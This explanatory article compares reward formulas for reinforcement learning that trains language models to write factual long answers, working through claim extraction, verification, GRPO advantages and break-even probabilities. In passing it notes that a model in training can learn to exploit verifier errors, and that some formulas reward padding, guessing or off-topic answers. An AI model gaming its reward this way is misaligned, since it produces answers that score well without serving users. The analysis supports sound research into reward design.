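# Reward formulas for training language models to write factual long answers: precision, recall, binary and composite rewards compared

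## How claims are checked and how the score trains the model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent statements that are false or that no source supports. These statements, usually called hallucinations, are hard to spot in long answers. A biography of several paragraphs can contain dozens of statements, most of them right and a few invented, and the invented ones look like the rest. One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program gives each answer a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

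In mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to compute because a program can compare the result with a known solution or run the code. A long factual answer has no answer key, and human checking costs about $4 per answer, according to an estimate in the 2023 paper that introduced the checking method FActScore. Researchers therefore use an automatic verifier, which splits an answer into claims, looks for evidence on each one and gives each a verdict. A formula then turns the verdicts into a reward. If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, a model can get the maximum reward by writing a single safe sentence. Rewarding the number of supported claims instead encourages padding.

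### From a question to a list of claims

A training step begins with a prompt, a question that calls for facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first released as a Meta paper in August 2025; hereafter the Meta study) used about 4,000 questions written by the model Llama 4, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025; hereafter the Binary RAR study) used real users' questions from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, keeping only those whose recorded answers contained checkable facts.

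The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, four in the Meta study and eight in the Binary RAR study. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. For example, one may give a birth year that another leaves out.

The next step is to extract the claims. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives a language model one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after it as context. The model writes out each checkable statement so that it stands alone. For example, "he founded it in 1993" becomes a claim that names the founder and the company. The model skips advice, opinions and fiction. FActScore, an older method that came from work on biographies, breaks down everything in the text, checkable or not.

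How finely the extractor splits an answer into claims affects every number calculated afterwards. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum. A rival method, SAFE, split it into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. Splitting a sentence this way counts one fact several times. Human raters who compared SAFE's lists with VeriScore's preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 choices. The Binary RAR study prompts its extractor to list as many fine-grained claims as possible, so an answer with 20 claims there may not have 20 under VeriScore. Claim counts are therefore hard to compare between studies, though they compare well within one.

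To find evidence, VeriScore sends each claim to Google as a search query and keeps up to ten results, each with its title, snippet and link. Most results neither support nor contradict the claim. When people labelled them by hand, the top result did one or the other 35.6% of the time, and the tenth 13.3%. The Binary RAR study avoids live search during training by collecting up to ten web pages per prompt beforehand, using the prompt's recorded answer as the query. It discards prompts with fewer than three pages. If the model then brings up something the recorded answer left out, the stored pages may not cover it.

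Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (the KLCF study, from Baidu), removed search from training because live checking is slow. They checked the starting model's own claims against a local copy of Wikipedia, then trained smaller models to replace the search. For evaluation, they too extracted claims, retrieved evidence and verified the claims against it. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Only Say What You Know* (the CAG study), which retested two of the earlier rewards.

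### Three verdicts, and why "not contradicted" is weaker than "supported"

A claim usually has several parts. For example, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in California in 1993" combines the founder, the place and the year. VeriScore labels a claim as supported if the evidence supports every part and contradicts none, and as contradicted if the evidence contradicts at least one part. It labels a claim as without evidence if the search results neither support nor contradict some part, or if some results support a part that others contradict.

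These verdicts occur at very different rates. The table compares the 320 claims that people labelled for Song and colleagues with two much larger sets from the KLCF study, where a language model judged claims that Qwen2.5-14B wrote. ELI5 contains everyday questions from an internet forum, and LongWiki-Gen contains questions that the KLCF team generated from Wikipedia articles.

| Claims | Supported | Contradicted | Without evidence |
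| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore sample, human labels (320) | 55.0% | 2.8% | 42.2% |
| KLCF, ELI5 questions (373,036) | 85.7% | 2.5% | 11.9% |
| KLCF, LongWiki-Gen questions (107,095) | 59.7% | 8.8% | 31.5% |

Contradictions are rare in all three sets, and claims without evidence are 3.5 to 15 times as common. A document contradicts a claim only if it discusses the same detail and gives a different account. If a model invents a prize for a minor nineteenth-century engineer, probably no web page denies that he won it, so the claim is classed as having no evidence. In the human-labelled sample, 97% of claims were not contradicted, but only 55% were supported. A reward that penalizes only contradictions would therefore miss nearly all of the unsupported claims.

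The stricter standard, which rewards only supported claims, makes the opposite mistake of treating some true claims like fabrications. A true claim can lack evidence because the search missed the right page or the claim was too vague to check. For example, one inconclusive claim in the VeriScore sample was that a journal had published an unnamed systematic review on nicotine in 2019. Song and colleagues accept this problem and merge contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" class, because there were too few contradictions to justify a separate class.

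The Binary RAR study uses one standard in training and another in its final test. During training, the verifier compares the whole answer with the documents in one pass and looks only for contradictions. It is instructed to accept information that the documents neither contain nor contradict. The final test splits answers into claims and counts only the supported ones. A model could therefore earn full reward in training and still do badly on the test if most of its errors were claims that the documents neither support nor contradict.

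A verdict can still be wrong. Three people labelled the same 50 claims for Song and colleagues, using the search results, and all three agreed on 82% of them. An automatic verifier also makes mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. The Meta study has no human check of its results. As a partial safeguard, it uses one version of VeriScore for training, in which Llama-3.3-70B extracts and verifies the claims, and the original version, which uses different models, for the final evaluation.

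### From rewards to an update

The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with a baseline, because the reward alone doesn't show how good an answer is for its question. An average answer to an easy question might score 0.9, while the best answer to a hard one might score 0.4. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the baseline.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. If the n answers have rewards R₁ to Rₙ, the advantage of answer i in the Meta study is

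Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)

The Binary RAR study and the KLCF study use the more common form, which also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

Suppose four answers to one prompt earn rewards of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76, and four answers to another earn 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages run from −0.03 to +0.03 in the first group and from −0.3 to +0.3 in the second, so the second prompt has ten times the weight in training. With the division, both groups have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A prompt on which the answers barely differ then counts as much as one on which they differ a lot, even if the small differences come from verifier mistakes.

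The choice also determines what a change to the formula can do. Doubling every reward doubles the advantages in the version without division and changes nothing in the other. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing in either. And if all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. (The divided form would then be zero over zero, and the KLCF team sets it to zero by hand.)

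The update raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in one update. Because every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, an invented date in an otherwise excellent answer becomes more likely, along with the true sentences around it. Training corrects this only over many samples, as answers without the date score slightly better.

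The objectives in the Binary RAR study and the KLCF study average over the tokens of each answer, so a token in a long answer has less weight in the update than one in a short answer with the same advantage. The Meta study's objective sums over tokens instead, so a token's weight does not depend on the answer's length.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict how much reward to expect from any point in an answer. This network is typically as large as the model being trained, which is why GRPO drops it, according to the Binary RAR study. PPO's advantage is that it can use a separate reward at each token, so it can penalize a claim that fails its check without penalizing the rest of the answer.

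Either algorithm can include a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence between the current model and a reference model, usually the one training started from. A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour, including what it already did well, but leaves it less free to change in ways that increase the reward. The Binary RAR study sets β to 0.001 for its model with 8 billion parameters and 0.003 for its model with 4 billion. The KLCF paper includes the penalty in its equation but omits it from runs that start from a raw pretrained model, because such a model has no good conversational behaviour to preserve. Those runs use a separate reward for general answer quality instead.

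### Test sets and the three numbers to read together

Six test sets account for most of the results:

- Biography asks for the life of a named person with a Wikipedia page. (The KLCF study lists its version under the name FActScore.)
- LongFact has questions that GPT-4 wrote about particular objects and concepts, each meant to draw an answer of several paragraphs.
- Factory is a set of hard factual prompts that people have verified. Leading models managed only about 40% precision on it when it came out in 2025.
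- LongWiki belongs to the hallucination benchmark HalluLens and comes with its own knowledge base for checking long answers.
- WildHallucination asks about real people, places and computing topics, with an emphasis on rare ones.
- AlpacaEval contains general user instructions. A judge model compares two answers to each, and nobody checks the facts.

The choice of test set can affect scores more than the choice of reward does. Using the same pipeline throughout, the Meta study measured the precision of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any factuality training as 60.0% on LongFact, 25.9% on Biography and 22.2% on the hard part of Factory. An average over several test sets therefore depends heavily on which sets it includes.

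Precision, the number of supported claims S divided by the number of all claims T, is the obvious main metric, but it doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader. An answer with one correct claim and no others scores 100%, the same as an answer with fifty. Claim volume, which is simply S, measures the number of supported claims but not whether they answer the question. The Meta study describes an extreme case, a model that recites the same Wikipedia article whatever the question, which would score very high on both precision and volume. Win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to a reference model's, detects that sort of failure, but a judge can prefer an answer that is full of errors.

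Two results in the Meta study show that precision, the number of supported claims and win rate can diverge. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, had a precision of 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B. Yet it produced more supported claims, 27.3 per answer compared with 21.9, and the judge preferred its answers 68% of the time (its win rate). The reverse happened when the Meta team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand. Precision rose from 45.0% to 67.8% and supported claims from 23.5 to 25.7 per answer, but the win rate was 37.8%, where 50% would mean parity, so the factuality figures alone did not show that the answers had become worse overall.

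Win rates depend on the opponent and the judge. The Meta study compares its trained model with the instruction-tuned model it started from, using GPT-4o as the judge. The KLCF study uses GPT-4.1 and often compares with an easier opponent, a raw pretrained model with ten worked examples in its prompt. It also runs each comparison twice with the order of the answers swapped, since judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. Comparing a win rate of 90% in one setting with 54% in the other therefore gives very little evidence about which reward was better.

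### Four answers and a break-even probability

Formulas are easier to compare on a fixed case. Suppose a model writes four answers to one request for a person's biography, and the verifier returns these counts:

| Answer | All claims (T) | Supported (S) | Contradicted | Without evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, short | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, solid | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| C, long | 40 | 30 | 4 | 6 |
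| D, mostly off the subject | 20 | 19 | 0 | 1 |

A gives only a few safe facts. B is what most readers would want, a full account with one wrong detail and one that nobody can confirm. C gives the most information but also has the most errors. D says a little about the person and then moves on to general facts about the profession, nearly all of them well documented. D's counts look better than B's, but the counts don't reflect that D hardly answers the question.

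The other tool for comparing formulas is the break-even probability: how likely a further claim must be to be supported before adding it raises the expected reward. Write R(S, T) for the reward of an answer with S supported claims out of T, and let the model add one claim that has probability p of coming back supported. The expected reward becomes

p · R(S+1, T+1) + (1 − p) · R(S, T+1)

Setting this equal to the old reward R(S, T) and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

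p* = [R(S, T) − R(S, T+1)] / [R(S+1, T+1) − R(S, T+1)]

The numerator is how much an unsupported claim lowers the score, and the denominator is the difference in score between a supported and an unsupported claim. If p* is 0.9, the formula discourages every claim that is less than 90% likely to pass, so the model learns to leave out facts it is less sure of. If p* is 0.2, even a guess with a 30% chance of passing raises the score on average. The model does not calculate this threshold. Answers whose added claims are likely enough to pass score above their group's average more often, and training makes such answers more common.

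The probability refers to the verdict, so a true claim that the search engine cannot confirm counts as a failure. The formula for p* also assumes that the reward depends only on S and T. If the reward depends only on contradictions, an extra claim without evidence does not lower the reward, and the relevant probability is the chance that some document conflicts with the claim.

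## Rewarding the share of claims that are supported

The simplest factuality reward is precision itself:

R = S/T

An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 gets 0.90, whether the other two are contradicted or merely lack evidence. An answer with 9 out of 10 gets the same. The formula has no value for an answer without checkable claims, such as "I don't know", because T is then zero. The Meta study avoids the division by zero by adding 1 to the denominator, which it calls smoothing:

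R = S/(T+1)

An answer with no claims now gets 0, the same as an answer with no supported claims. The smoothing also changes which answers score best, especially when answers are short.

### When another claim raises the score

Suppose the model adds one claim that has probability p of being supported. On average, S/T becomes (S + p)/(T + 1). This is an improvement if

(S + p) · T > S · (T + 1)

which simplifies to p > S/T. The break-even probability is therefore the answer's current precision, just as a new grade raises a student's average only if it is better than the average so far. Answer B has 18 supported claims out of 20, so its break-even is 0.90. Adding a claim that is 85% likely to pass would lower its expected reward.

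For the smoothed formula, the same steps give p > S/(T+1), which means p > 0.857 for answer B. With either formula, the break-even value of p equals the answer's current score.

Under a precision reward, how certain a claim must be to raise the score depends on the precision of the rest of the answer. The original Llama model in the Meta study had a precision of 22.2% on the hard part of Factory. At that level, adding a claim with a one-in-three chance of being supported raises the score on average, so the reward encourages some poor guesses on hard questions. If 95% of an answer's claims are already supported, adding one with a 90% chance lowers the score on average. A model that starts with low precision can increase its reward by dropping weak claims or adding better ones, so its answers may get shorter or longer.

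In the long run, however, S/T favours very short answers. Suppose the model's safest claim about a person has a 99% chance of passing, the next 97%, the next 95%, and so on in steps of two points. Under S/T, the best answer is the first claim alone, with an expected reward of 0.99, because every further claim lowers the average. Under S/(T+1), the expected reward is only 0.495 for that one claim and peaks at 0.819 for nine claims. Smoothing the formula by adding 1 to the denominator removes the incentive to write a single safe claim, but the best answer is still short.

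Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an independent attempt to reproduce five training methods, rewrite the smoothed formula as

S/(T+1) = P · T/(T+1)

where P is precision. If two answers have the same precision, the one with more claims gets the higher reward. The multiplier T/(T+1) is 0.50 for one claim, 0.83 for five, 0.95 for twenty and 0.98 for forty. Going from one claim to five therefore makes a large difference, while going from twenty to forty adds less than three points.

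### Scoring the four answers

The table shows the reward each formula gives the four example answers and their advantages, not divided by the standard deviation, if they form one GRPO group.

| Answer | S/T | Advantage | S/(T+1) | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, short (5 of 5 supported) | 1.000 | +0.100 | 0.833 | +0.002 |
| B, solid (18 of 20) | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.857 | +0.025 |
| C, long (30 of 40) | 0.750 | −0.150 | 0.732 | −0.100 |
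| D, mostly off the subject (19 of 20) | 0.950 | +0.050 | 0.905 | +0.073 |

Under S/T, the short answer A scores highest. B, the answer most readers would want, scores exactly the group average, so the update doesn't reinforce it. Smoothing raises B's score above A's and gives B a small positive advantage.

Smoothing doesn't help with D, the off-topic answer. D scores higher than B under both formulas, and with smoothing it becomes the best of the four. The two answers have the same number of claims, so the added 1 affects them almost equally, and D has one more supported claim.

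C scores lowest under both formulas, although it has 12 more supported claims than B. It makes 20 more claims in total, so only 60% of the extra claims were supported, far below B's break-even rate of 90%.

### Early use in preference training

Researchers first used the share of supported claims to rank stored answers for DPO. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers per question, scored them with FActScore and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. Models trained with this method, FactTune, made more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than the models they started from, on both biographies and medical questions. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied a similar ranking only to instructions that call for facts, pairing the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct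 facts.

### Training on precision alone

The Meta study used smoothed precision, computed during training, as a reward for GRPO. In one run, the reward had no term for detail or relevance, and the only addition to smoothed precision was a score of −1 for output that broke the required format. Averaged over six test sets, precision rose from 45.0% for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 69.7% for the trained model. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.1. The judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5% of the time.

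However, GRPO started from a version of that model that the Meta team had already fine-tuned on examples of the new format, in which the model reasons before it answers. The fine-tuned model had a precision of 55.9% and made only 17.5 supported claims per answer. Compared with that model, GRPO added 13.8 points of precision and 12.5 supported claims per answer.

In one comparison run, the KLCF study used GRPO with FActScore as the reward to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model already trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model. On LongWiki, precision rose from 0.532 to 0.647 and recall fell from 0.503 to 0.472. On LongFact, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 29.6% of the time.

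DPO with the same score had much less effect, changing LongWiki precision from 0.532 to 0.538 and recall from 0.503 to 0.502. Its win rate on LongFact was 47.2%.

The KLCF team also ran GRPO on the base Qwen2.5-14B model with FActScore as the reward, and reported that precision again rose while recall fell.

Amatya and colleagues' first attempt to reproduce the Meta method left out the relevance term, so it is another test of smoothed precision. They trained for 400 steps, a tenth of the published number, and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision rose slightly and the number of supported claims fell. Because the reward stayed flat during training, they treat the result as evidence about the limited training, not about the method. A rerun with the relevance term behaved the same way.

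The table compares these results. Recall in the KLCF rows is S/K capped at 1, with K = 32 for LongWiki and 64 for the other two. Alpaca-Fact is a set of fact-seeking questions taken from AlpacaEval.

| Run and test set | Precision before → after | Supported claims or recall before → after | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta study, six sets, from the original model | 45.0% → 69.7% | 23.5 → 30.0 claims | 43.5% |
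| Meta study, six sets, from the fine-tuned model | 55.9% → 69.7% | 17.5 → 30.0 claims | not reported |
| KLCF study, LongWiki | 53.2% → 64.7% | recall 0.503 → 0.472 | not reported |
| KLCF study, LongFact | 76.0% → 78.0% | recall 0.403 → 0.406 | 29.6% |
| KLCF study, Factory | 28.6% → 35.1% | recall 0.138 → 0.143 | 30.2% |
| Amatya and colleagues, Biography | 35.8% → 36.9% | 12.1 → 10.9 claims | not reported |
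| Amatya and colleagues, Alpaca-Fact | 61.9% → 64.7% | 20.0 → 18.1 claims | not reported |

### Do precision rewards shorten answers?

Papers in this field often state that rewarding precision alone leads to short or cautious answers. The CAG study says the Meta reward includes detail and relevance terms to avoid overly short answers. The KLCF study argues that a narrow focus on precision makes models conservative. The Meta team writes in its introduction that optimising factuality alone taught the model to give much shorter and less detailed answers.

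The Meta team's own precision-only run contradicts this, at least if "less detailed" means fewer supported claims. The resulting model made 28% more supported claims than the original model and 71% more than the fine-tuned model. FactTune also increased the number of correct statements.

The KLCF run supports the statement on LongWiki, but the effect is small. Recall fell from 0.503 to 0.472, a loss of about one supported claim per answer, from 16 to 15, if few answers went over the cap of 32. On LongFact and Factory, recall rose very slightly, so the distilled model didn't trade recall for precision on every benchmark.

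In the Meta run, the total number of claims per answer fell from 45.6 to 40.1, because the trained model made 12 fewer unsupported claims and 6.5 more supported ones than the original model. The total on LongWiki probably fell too, from about 30 claims to 23. This is a rough estimate made by dividing the approximate number of supported claims by the precision, and the average of many ratios isn't the ratio of the averages. Both models arguably wrote less, although the one in the Meta run gave more supported information.

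Neither study tested why the number of supported claims rose in one case and fell in the other, so the following explanations are inferences from the published figures.

The Meta reward smooths precision by adding 1 to the claim count in the denominator, which plain FActScore precision does not do. This makes little difference for long answers like those the Meta model was writing. Going from 30 claims to 40 raises the multiplier from 0.968 to 0.976, less than one point, while precision in that run rose by 13.8 points from the fine-tuned model. Smoothing could have prevented a collapse into one-line answers, but it is unlikely to have produced most of the extra claims. The shortened run by Amatya and colleagues had the same smoothing and still lost supported claims, though its flat reward makes it weak evidence.

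To make the fine-tuning examples, the Meta team sampled ten answers to each question and kept the one with the highest precision. The resulting model made 17.5 supported claims, compared with 23.5 for the original. Selecting for precision may well have shortened the answers, although the new reasoning format could also have contributed. GRPO then started from unusually brief answers, so some of its gain may just be a return to facts the original model already mentioned. This can't explain the whole gain, because the final model's 30.0 supported claims are well above the original's 23.5.

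The distilled model in the KLCF study also seems to have had room to say more. Its recall on LongFact was 0.403, while the raw Qwen2.5-14B, prompted with ten worked examples, reached 0.614. But training on FActScore left the distilled model's recall almost unchanged, so a brief starting model may make an increase possible but doesn't seem to guarantee one.

**The test sets.** The KLCF figures give some support to this explanation, since the same trained model lost recall on LongWiki but kept it on LongFact and Factory. Another run in that study rewarded only a model's average estimate of how likely each claim was to be true. Its recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369 on LongWiki but rose from 0.614 to 0.633 on LongFact. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference, because precision is much lower on Factory than on LongWiki. The counting method might matter, since the LongWiki scores come from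 that benchmark's own procedure and the LongFact and Factory scores come from a version of VeriScore. The Meta ablation reports only averages over six test sets, which could hide a fall in recall on one of them.

The two training setups also differ in ways that could affect length. The per-token averaging in the KLCF study favours good short answers over equally good long ones. The study's own reward penalises answers over 850 tokens, and if the FActScore run had that penalty too, it could explain some of the lost recall. We can't tell which of these factors mattered without a run that changes one at a time.

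### Higher precision with lower win rates

The studies agree more on win rates than on claim counts. Judges preferred the precision-trained model less than half the time in the Meta run (43.5%) and in the KLCF run on both LongFact (29.6%) and Factory (30.2%). Amatya and colleagues found something similar when they retrained FLAME with 70 billion parameters. Its precision on biographies was 54.2%, above the published 47.9%, but its win rate against a model with ordinary preference training was 37.7%, below the 51.2% the FLAME team had reported. Amatya and colleagues had to substitute other reward models and another judge, so this is not an exact replication.

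On LongFact, the judge preferred the untrained model about 70% of the time, even though its instructions were to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness. Missing facts can't easily explain this, because precision and recall were both slightly higher after training. The trained model's answers must have become worse in some way that the claim counts don't measure, such as readability or relevance.

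The Meta team attributes the low win rate in its own run to facts that were less relevant to the question, which is also the problem with answer D. Another run supports this explanation. When the team added a small bonus for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's, the win rate rose from 43.5% to 54.4%, while precision fell by only 1.6 points and the number of supported claims fell by one per answer.

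## Adding recall: F1@K, claim counts and fact checklists

A precision reward sets no target for how much an answer should say. Recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, would set one, but nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts for an open question. Researchers have instead used a fixed number of expected facts, a count of claims, or a checklist drawn from the model's own earlier answers.

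### How F1@K works

The fixed number comes from Wei and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024 along with the LongFact questions and the checking method SAFE. They assume that a reader wants K facts and measure recall against that number. Song and colleagues adopted the score for VeriScore in this form, where P is precision and R is recall:

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. For example, an answer with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 scores 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.55.

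Until an answer has more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

This is the smoothed precision from the previous section, S/(T+1), with K in place of the 1 and a factor of 2 that doesn't affect the ranking. For an answer with 20 claims, adding 64 to the denominator changes the score far more than adding 1, which has little effect.

The break-even probability follows in the same way as before. A further claim with probability p of being supported raises the expected score if

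p > S/(T + K)

which is half the current F1@K. For answer B, with 18 of 20 claims supported, that is 0.45 if K is 20 and 0.21 if K is 64, compared with 0.90 under plain precision. Because F1@K can't exceed 1, the break-even value stays below 0.5 until the answer reaches K supported claims. Up to that point, a claim with an even chance of passing always raises the expected score.

Once the answer has K supported claims, recall stays at 1 and only precision can change the score, so the break-even value jumps. With K = 20, it is 0.46 for an answer with 19 of 21 claims supported and 0.91 for an answer with 20 of 22. The formula therefore encourages a model to guess freely until it has K supported claims and to add almost no doubtful claims after that.

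In the previous section's example, each claim the model adds is less certain than the one before. Its best answer under S/(T+1) had nine claims and an expected precision of 91%. Under F1@64, its best answer has 38 claims and an expected precision of 62%, and the last claim has only a 25% chance of passing.

The table gives the scores of the four example answers, with their advantages in one GRPO group, not divided by the standard deviation.

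| Answer | F1@20 | Advantage | F1@64 | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, short (5 of 5 supported) | 0.40 | −0.38 | 0.15 | −0.26 |
| B, solid (18 of 20) | 0.90 | +0.12 | 0.43 | +0.03 |
| C, long (30 of 40) | 0.86 | +0.08 | 0.58 | +0.18 |
| D, mostly off the subject (19 of 20) | 0.95 | +0.17 | 0.45 | +0.05 |

The short answer A, which scored highest under S/T, now comes last by a wide margin. B scores higher than C if K is below 22, and C scores higher if K is above 22. D beats B at both settings, as it did under the precision rewards, because F1@K also uses only the counts.

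### The dispute over K

Song and colleagues set K for each dataset to the median number of claims their extractor found in the answers of all the models they tested. This gave 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for ShareGPT, a collection of general chatbot conversations. The KLCF study uses 64 for LongFact. The CAG study describes K as the median number of supported claims, which is a lower target when models make many mistakes.

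Amatya and colleagues fixed K at 20 for biographies, the median from their own earlier pool of models. Answer B then beats answer C by 0.90 to 0.86, but with Song and colleagues' K of 26, C wins by 0.86 to 0.78. Both values of K are medians for the same kind of question, and they differ because different models wrote the answers. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool of models could change F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers, a larger change than four of the five training methods they tested produced.

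The Meta study rejects the measure for a related reason. It calls K "semi-arbitrary", argues that it doesn't reflect how many claims one should expect, and reports the number of supported claims directly. It also objects that recall can exceed 1, but the VeriScore formula caps recall at 1.

Their main objection seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, and it matters more for a reward than for a test score.

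A median of what models usually write doesn't measure how much there is to say on a particular question. Suppose only eight facts about an obscure engineer are on record, and a model states only those eight. With K = 64, the break-even value is 8/72, or 0.11, so adding an invented claim with a 12% chance of passing the fact check raises the expected score. The incentive to guess grows as the model knows fewer facts, because the break-even value falls.

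Song and colleagues point out that F1@K also favours long answers in ordinary evaluation. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5. The one that averaged about 16 sentences per answer scored 56.0 on average, while the one that averaged about 9 scored 43.5. They attribute the gap to the shorter answers' lower recall. F1@K penalises short answers even when the question needs only a brief reply.

None of the training runs compared here used F1@K itself as an online reward. The KLCF and CAG studies use it only for evaluation, and none of the three online methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced includes it in the reward. The incentives described above therefore follow from the formula, and no GRPO or PPO experiment here confirms them. The closest evidence comes from offline training.

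### FactAlign: F1@100 as a label

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) used F1@K to label stored answers as desirable or undesirable, with an answer counted as desirable if its F1@100 was above 0.75. Its training method, KTO, needs only a label for each answer, not the pairs that DPO uses.

This target demands long answers. An answer with 60 claims, all supported, scores exactly 0.75 and counts as undesirable, while one with 140 claims, 49 of them unsupported, scores 0.76 and counts as desirable. To counteract such errors, Huang and Chen added a second set of labels that marks a sentence as desirable only if the verifier supports every claim in it. The sentence labels had twice the weight of the answer labels in training.

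Each of the three training rounds used new questions and new answers from the current model. Huang and Chen mixed in general preference data to keep the model useful for other tasks. At test time, they asked every model to give as many details and examples as possible.

| Model | F1@100 before → after | Precision before → after | Claims per answer before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 66.8 → 135.1 |
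| Phi-3-Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 81.5 → 106.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 121.5 → 132.6 |

Gemma's score rose mainly because its answers doubled in length, while its precision went up by about two points. Llama-3-8B, which already wrote more than 100 claims per answer, gained more in precision than in length.

(The paper's printed formula for recall divides all claims by K, including unsupported ones. The published scores fit the usual definition better. Gemma's initial precision and claim count imply an F1@100 of about 62 if recall counts only supported claims, and about 72 if it counts all of them.)

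Runs with one component removed help separate the components' effects. After a single round, the full method gave Gemma an F1@100 of 77.1 and a precision of 78.4%. Without the sentence labels, these fell to 73.1 and 73.3%, so precision depended heavily on judging sentences separately. Training on general preference data alone gave 68.9 and 69.9%. Training on factuality data alone gave 61.3 and 65.7%, which was no better than the starting model on F1@100 and much worse on precision. That model also often repeated itself.

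Huang and Chen also varied the shares of labels that came from a precision threshold and from a recall threshold. Increasing either share improved the model on the corresponding measure, so the balance between precision and recall can be adjusted, at least in offline training.

An independent attempt by Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the large gain for Gemma. When they retrained the model for three rounds without the general preference data, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points, compared with the published rise of 24.8. Huang and Chen's own result without that data was similar, a fall of 0.4 points, so the retraining mostly confirms how much the method depends on including that data. The released FactAlign model improved on its starting point by 2.7 points. But when Amatya and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supported claims on Alpaca-Fact fell from 19.9 to 18.1 per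 answer and precision from 61.8% to 59.8%.

### From a claim count to a checklist

The KLCF study tested two online rewards that encourage fuller answers without fixing K. The simpler one adds a term for the number of claims to FActScore precision. The paper gives no formula or weight for this term, so its break-even probability is unknown. (The Meta study has a similar term, based on a logarithm, which the next section covers.)

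The other reward, KLCF itself, replaces K with a list of facts for each question. Before training, Li and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from the raw pretrained model, extracted the claims, and kept those that Wikipedia supported. They then removed duplicates and unimportant items, which for the 14-billion-parameter model reduced about 38 supported claims per question to a checklist of about 11 facts.

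During training, a smaller model compares each new answer with the checklist. It marks every fact on the list as consistent with the answer, contradictory to it or missing from it. Two rewards follow from the counts:

recall reward = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

precision reward = consistent / (consistent + contradictory)

The precision reward is 0 if the answer addresses none of the facts. Suppose an answer gets six of 11 facts right and one wrong, and leaves out four. Its recall reward is 6/11, or 0.55, and its precision reward is 6/7, or 0.86. If the model attempts one of the missing facts and gets it wrong, recall stays the same and precision drops to 0.75. With equal weights on the two rewards, the attempt raises the expected combined reward if it has at least a 50% chance of being right.

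The checklist can't judge claims about anything else, so KLCF has a third reward for truthfulness. A separate model gives every claim in the answer a score s between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true, and the reward is the average:

truthfulness reward = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T

For a claim outside the checklist, this works like a precision reward, because the claim raises the average only if its score is above the current average. The whole reward is

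R = κ · recall + γ · precision + μ · truthfulness + 0.1 · general quality + length penalty + format penalty

where κ, γ and μ add up to 1. The general quality score comes from a model trained on human preferences. The length penalty starts at 850 tokens and reaches −1 at 2,048. With the weights that Li and colleagues chose, one more checklist fact adds about 0.023 through the recall term. Past 850 tokens, that is worth the penalty on only about 27 extra tokens, so the reward favours compact answers.

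This design should handle answer D better than F1@K does. General facts about a profession are unlikely to appear on a checklist about one person, so they would earn no recall credit. But a true and relevant fact also earns no recall credit if it appeared in none of the raw model's eight answers. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want to train the model to express facts it has already learned, not to teach it new ones.

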